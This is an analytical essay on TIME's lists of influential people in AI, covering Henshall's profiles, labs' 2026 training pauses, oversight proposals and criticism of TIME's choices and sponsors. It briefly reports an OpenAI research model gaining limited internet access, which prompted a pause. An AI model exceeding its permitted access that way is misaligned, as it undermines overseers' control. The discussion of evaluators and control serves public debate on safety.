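TIME's 2023 list also includes Henshall's profiles of Daniel Gross, an investor in AI companies, and Andrew Hopkins, whose company Exscientia used AI to design drugs. It is unconfirmed whether either profile mentions catastrophic risk, so we can't conclude from the other profiles that Henshall raised the subject with everyone. In 2024 Gross co-founded Safe Superintelligence with Ilya Sutskever. To avoid the pressure of product launches, the company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Gross left for Meta the following year.

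TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) again lists the Amodeis, Brockman and Ibrahim among the leaders. Perrigo wrote the Amodeis' entry alone this time, and their title is given simply as co-founders. Brockman, who had his own entry in 2023, shares one with Altman and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer.

### Whether a careful company slows the race or joins it

Some evidence suggests that rivals do copy Anthropic. TIME's 2024 entry on Dario Amodei credits Anthropic as the first laboratory to commit to safety measures in proportion to a new model's risks before training it. OpenAI and DeepMind later adopted similar policies. However, these were written commitments, which are tested only when keeping them conflicts with a company's interests.

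However, Anthropic's own success as a competitor gives every other laboratory a reason to hurry, whatever Anthropic's founders intended. The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026) calls it one of the world's most valuable companies.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026, with OpenAI acting first. In *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026), Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said that frontier training now runs without a live internet connection and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. Because an incident prompted the September pause, the pause is poor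 evidence that OpenAI was following Anthropic's example. The incident also exposes a gap in Brockman's argument, since learning from public releases does little about a model that causes trouble before release.

Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay on 30 November, when Amodei published a sequel to his September essay calling for a slowdown. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights, the files a thief would need to copy the model. Amodei called the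 delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. Lifland works with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. His estimate is compatible with Amodei's description. Six weeks could be half of a three-month lead, so the delay may set Anthropic back considerably. But it gives the world little extra time, because Anthropic's other research and its rivals' work continue.

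Anthropic has made a less dramatic promise that may matter more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Lifland estimated that continuing this throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The delays add up because the rule applies to every new model, and they slow the process by which AI speeds up its own development.

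Better evidence on the theory of change would come from seeing which companies follow others when caution puts them at a disadvantage. If OpenAI and Google adopted the 14-day wait without a law or accident to push them, Amodei could fairly claim that Anthropic had influenced them. If they brought releases forward while Anthropic waited, Hendrycks's account of the race would seem more plausible. Neither result would show how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic, which is the main question in dispute.

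### Whether safety can keep up with capability

Legg, Brockman and Amodei all bet that people can make AI safe while making it more powerful. Yudkowsky thought they couldn't, so he wanted AI development halted. The disagreement isn't strictly between companies and outsiders, since Christiano, who was outside the companies by 2023, still defended his work on RLHF.

Studying safety on advanced models makes sense because some problems don't appear in weak ones and a capable model can help with the research. The difficulty is having enough time to do it. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks very small, and he appears to think slowing down within the United States would be enough. Lifland replied that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI.

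Both sides can cite the 2026 pauses in their favor. Anthropic set a higher standard, judged that it did not yet meet it, and waited, as a careful developer should. But five years after its founding, it had also reached the point of training a new model before its security and alignment work was ready.

Legg's forecast will be hard to judge in 2028 unless someone first defines "solved". One usable standard would be whether a laboratory can predict how its models will behave. Before training a much stronger model, the laboratory would publish what it expected the model to do in situations where it could gain by misbehaving, and outsiders would then test the model with methods the laboratory hadn't seen. Success over several generations of models would support Legg, though it wouldn't prove that the next model was safe, and a single serious failure could prove the pessimists right and do great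 harm.

### Who should set the limits

In Brockman's 2023 profile, OpenAI decides when a model is ready for the public. Whittlestone thought the companies needed more outside scrutiny, and Amodei's position is now much closer to hers. In his November essay, he proposed that companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally. The government or testers it licenses would examine the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could also block both releases and internal training. Another proposal would make the waiting period a legal requirement, starting at 60 to 90 days. Lifland thought this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

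Lifland supports the risk assessments, the testing and the embedded evaluators. He also supports the power to block, though he expects contested decisions, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interest against their own. Lifland and Amodei disagree about whether to pause AI development. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume, as slowly as the United States could go without losing.

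Part of this is a factual question about China that only a real attempt at negotiation would answer. The case for outside control is easier to test. If embedded evaluators kept finding serious problems that the companies' own assessments had missed, few people could defend leaving the decision to the companies.

Governments can also want fewer limits on AI than a company does. In February 2026 Amodei refused to drop a contractual ban on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon denied any interest in such uses but insisted on unrestricted access. It labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Claude. According to 凤凰网, some of Anthropic's investors complained that Amodei wouldn't listen to experienced people in the industry, even about a threat this serious.

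## The dispute over whom TIME chose and how it framed risk

Published criticism of the TIME100 AI is mostly about who was and wasn't included. No known criticism names Henshall. The closest is a complaint by the technology site Gizmodo that the 2023 list presented Anthropic's written constitution for its models as leading the way in ethical AI, when the document mainly sets up guardrails, which don't always work. Henshall and Perrigo wrote the Amodei profile, so the complaint applies to them if it applies to anyone. It has some force, because training a model on written principles doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them, but it doesn't show that the profile described Anthropic's method wrongly.

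### The missing scientists

The day after the first list came out, Matthew Mayo (2023) reported in *Time 100 AI* that people on Twitter kept naming two omissions, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Andrej Karpathy. Schmidhuber did early work on neural networks that process sequences, and Karpathy had led AI at Tesla and published popular programming lessons. Mayo, who edits the data-science site KDnuggets, thought other people were missing too. He read the list as a snapshot of how a popular magazine presents AI to the public and declined to endorse it as authoritative.

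Analytics India Magazine named nine people it thought TIME had overlooked. They included David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Ian Goodfellow, who invented an early method of generating images. Two more, Mira Murati and Jakub Pachocki, held senior posts at OpenAI. Analytics Drift's *TIME Notably Omits Schmidhuber and Bengio from List* mistakenly objected that TIME had left out Yoshua Bengio, who was on the list.

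The most revealing of the nine is Ashish Vaswani, a lead author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. Two of his co-authors, Noam Shazeer and Aidan Gomez, made the list as chief executives of Character.AI and Cohere. All three helped invent the transformer, so TIME probably gave weight to what they were doing in 2023. Its press release, TIME (2023), describes the 100 as people "shaping today's AI landscape", a criterion that favours someone running a prominent company over someone whose major discovery is several years old.

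That doesn't explain the absence of Murati and Pachocki, who were helping to build OpenAI's models at the time. But OpenAI already had five places, and giving it more would have left less room for people outside the industry. Daphne Koller, another of the nine, runs a drug-discovery company and got a place in 2024.

### How corporate the list was

Gizmodo also found a "heavy corporate bent" and wrongly reported that most of the 100 people listed were chief executives, 43 in all. Forty-three is less than half, and TIME gives it as the number of "CEOs, founders and co-founders", without saying that they all ran companies. Judging by the job titles in the Daily Tribune and on TIME's page, about 45 people fit that description. Roughly 13 of them founded or ran research institutes, charities or campaign groups, including Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, who started an independent research institute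 after losing her job at Google.

The figure of 43 also leaves out many people who worked in the industry without founding or running a company, such as Ibrahim and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. About half the people on the list had their main post at a company or an investment firm, so Gizmodo's impression was reasonable, even though the number it relied on measures something else. Gizmodo also acknowledged that TIME had included many of the industry's critics.

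TIME confirms that 41 of the 100 were women or nonbinary, but only six of the 25 leaders were women, which leaves 35 among the other 75. TIME could choose freely among artists and researchers, but companies and their investors had already decided who would be chief executive.

There is no known published complaint about regional balance, though the 2023 list gives grounds for one. Only about a dozen of the 100 worked in Asia, Africa or the Middle East, three of them in China. Chinese companies and investment firms had two people among the leaders and innovators in 2023, but four on TIME's 2025 list and at least eight on its 2026 list. Developments in Chinese AI may explain the increase better than any change in editorial policy, since two of the best-known Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were only founded in 2023.

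### Musk, Huang and the film stars

In 2024, critics complained that TIME had chosen celebrities over Elon Musk. Herzlich (2024) reported an uproar on social media in *No 'Time' for Musk*, a New York Post article of 7 September. Users objected that Musk was absent while the actress Scarlett Johansson was on the cover. One accused TIME of a personal vendetta, and others questioned the choice of the Bollywood actor Anil Kapoor and the YouTuber Marques Brownlee.

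The vendetta theory is weak. TIME (2024) wrote that 91 of the 100 people on its second list were new, so Musk was one of 91 who lost their places. He returned in 2025 and kept his place in 2026. His supporters could still reasonably ask why he was dropped, because at least five of the nine people who stayed on ran AI companies or divisions, including his rivals Altman and Dario Amodei.

Johansson had accused OpenAI of imitating her voice for its chatbot, and OpenAI withdrew the voice after she objected. Few people outside the company had affected its product so directly. That is a decent argument for including her on the list, but a weaker one for putting her on the cover, which she shared with 17 others.

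Two years later, TIME left Nvidia executive Jensen Huang off the list. Gizmodo's *Guess Who Didn’t Make TIME’s Top 100 People in AI List?* pointed out that Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, more than double the year before. TIME also omitted Mark Zuckerberg and Demis Hassabis but included the actor Ben Affleck and the celebrity Paris Hilton. Gizmodo concluded that TIME had favoured pop-culture figures over the people who supply the AI industry.

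Huang's absence is hard to defend if influence is the test, but the wider charge doesn't match the list. TIME included the heads of the chip companies Broadcom, Micron and Cerebras and of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Entertainers and artists also fell from nine of 23 entries in the innovators category in 2023 to three of 24 in 2025 and two of 24 in 2026. One of those two is Affleck, who founded an AI film-tools company that Netflix bought for a reported $587 million.

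### What TIME thinks the list is for

TIME has replied to such complaints in general terms. For the 2026 list, Jacobs wrote that the 100 "best represent the year's key storylines" and, in TIME's opinion, have the most influence over them. Under that test, the editors can drop someone who is as powerful as ever but whose story hasn't changed much, which may be what happened to Huang.

In 2023 TIME described the list in two ways that don't fit together well. Jacobs called the group "a map of the relationships and power centers driving the development of AI". In the press release, TIME's chief executive, Jessica Sibley, linked the list to the magazine's mission of highlighting people and ideas "making the world a better, more equitable place". Only the first description requires the list to include people who use their power to do harm.

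Gebru said in a post that she was honoured to appear with friends and colleagues, "along with some of the worst people. May their influence wane." People of Color in Tech's *TIME100 AI Spotlights Diverse Leaders In AI Influencers List* (2023) quoted the post on 12 September. Companies generally treat a place on the list as an honour. The State of AI (2026) noted that by lunchtime on the day the latest list came out, the robot maker AgiBot and the image library Shutterstock had each announced that one of their people was on it.

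### Extinction risk and present harms

Some researchers think that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Several people on the TIME100 AI list had made this argument, and TIME had reported it. In April 2023, Perrigo's entry on Margaret Mitchell for TIME's general list of influential people described her view that talk of AI hastening the end of the world helps the companies promoting it. There is no known published complaint that the TIME100 AI itself gave extinction too much space.

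A warning that a product could end humanity also advertises how powerful the product is, which is a good reason to be wary when a chief executive gives the warning. The argument is weaker against Yudkowsky, who wanted governments to ban the companies' most important work, and it can't show whether the danger is real.

TIME's selection was fairly balanced. By a rough count, nine of the 25 thinkers were prominent critics of AI's present harms or of exaggerated claims about it, including Mitchell, Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender. Eight had warned of catastrophe or worked on preventing it, including Hinton, Bengio and Christiano.

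The profile of Mitchell for the AI list is an interview, with Perrigo's contact line under it. He asked what kept her up at night. Mitchell, who was chief AI ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said she was more "infuriated" than worried by an insular culture that disproportionately excludes women and people of colour. She said companies now claimed to be aligning AI with human values without understanding that people hold different ones. Her point is a serious objection to defining alignment as doing what an AI's makers want.

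She also thought companies exploited words such as "learn", which mean different things for machines and people. TIME put a leading critic of extinction talk on its AI list, but its interview with her never mentions extinction.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related criticism of the industry. Rouse (2023), writing for their research centre at Princeton, says they started the newsletter *AI Snake Oil* in 2022 to debunk exaggerated claims about what AI can do. It had 13,000 readers by the time of the list. Their scepticism applies to both sides of the argument, since sales pitches and extinction warnings both depend on claims about AI's abilities. TIME interviewed the pair, but the interviewer's identity is unconfirmed.

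None of the profiles credited to Henshall is of a critic like these, and most are of people who worked on catastrophic risk or ran a company whose leaders talked about it. Someone who read only his profiles would probably think people in AI were more preoccupied with catastrophe than the full list suggests. That may simply reflect how TIME divided the work, since Henshall already covered the safety debate.

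### TIME's owners and business partners

On the day the list was published in 2023, Jacobs disclosed that TIME's owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, had invested in AI start-ups, as had Salesforce, the software company that Marc Benioff runs. Jacobs added that TIME had disclosed the investments "where relevant". TIME's interview with Mitchell, for example, says that Salesforce had invested in Hugging Face.

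TIME's *Jan Leike*, the following year's profile of a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, discloses that Salesforce had invested in Anthropic and that a licensing and technology agreement gives OpenAI access to TIME's archives. TIME and OpenAI announced the agreement in June 2024, nine months after Henshall's profile of Brockman, so it is unlikely to have influenced that profile.

The Anthropic investment is more awkward, because Salesforce's venture fund had invested in the company in May 2023, before the first list. It is unconfirmed whether the Amodei profile disclosed this. Herzlich reported that Salesforce had also invested in OpenAI, but this too is unconfirmed, and TIME's note on Leike names Salesforce only as an investor in Anthropic. A TIME spokesperson told Herzlich that the 2024 list included disclosures for every company that Salesforce's venture fund had backed.

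Salesforce's own staff have also appeared on the list. Clara Shih, who ran its AI business, was among the leaders in 2023, with a profile by Issie Lapowsky. Its chief scientist, Silvio Savarese, followed in 2024, and another AI executive, Adam Evans, in 2025. Nobody on the 2023 list worked for Amazon, Apple, IBM or Oracle, so a sceptic could fairly ask why Salesforce had a place. TIME could answer that Salesforce was a large company selling AI products, but without seeing the nominations, outsiders can't tell whether it mattered that Salesforce's chief executive also co-owned the magazine.

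TIME also earns money from events connected with the list. In 2023 it announced that Meta would present a dinner for women in AI and Intel a series of talks, and both companies had people on the list. Cognizant, a technology-services company, was the main partner for the dinner in 2024, according to TIME (2024), and its chief executive, Ravi Kumar S, was listed among the leaders in 2025. A single case proves little, but sponsorship gives TIME a reason to please such companies, even when TIME discloses it.

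### Henshall's move to Open Philanthropy

In July 2024, ten months after the list appeared, Henshall joined Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team as a programme associate, according to the organisation's staff page. He had worked for the consultancy Bain & Company and taken a master's degree in public policy at Harvard.

The move could matter because reporters sometimes hope to work in the field they cover, and may go easy on people who could help them get there. They may also share the field's assumptions about which problems matter. The connection would be closer if Open Philanthropy had already funded Hendrycks's or Christiano's organisation, or had helped pay for Henshall's fellowship. Readers would then have had good reason to want to know, just as they did with Salesforce. It is unconfirmed whether Open Philanthropy had done either by September 2023.

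However, the job Henshall took in 2024 is not evidence of what he wanted in 2023. A year of reporting on AI policy could easily have given him the interest that led to the job. TIME put Open Philanthropy's president, Cari Tuna, on the 2024 list two months after he joined her organisation, but there is no evidence that he was involved in her selection.

Grants and job dates can show a motive at most. The profiles are better evidence, and Hendrycks's 2023 papers support what Henshall reported about him. The known mistakes don't all favor one side. The claim that Anthropic had built interpretability into Claude 2 made a company known for its concern about safety look better, while the wrong date in the Bengio profile, which is probably Henshall's, made Bengio's warnings look less independent than they were. The choice of subjects can be slanted even if the reporting is accurate, but it is unknown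 whether Henshall chose his.
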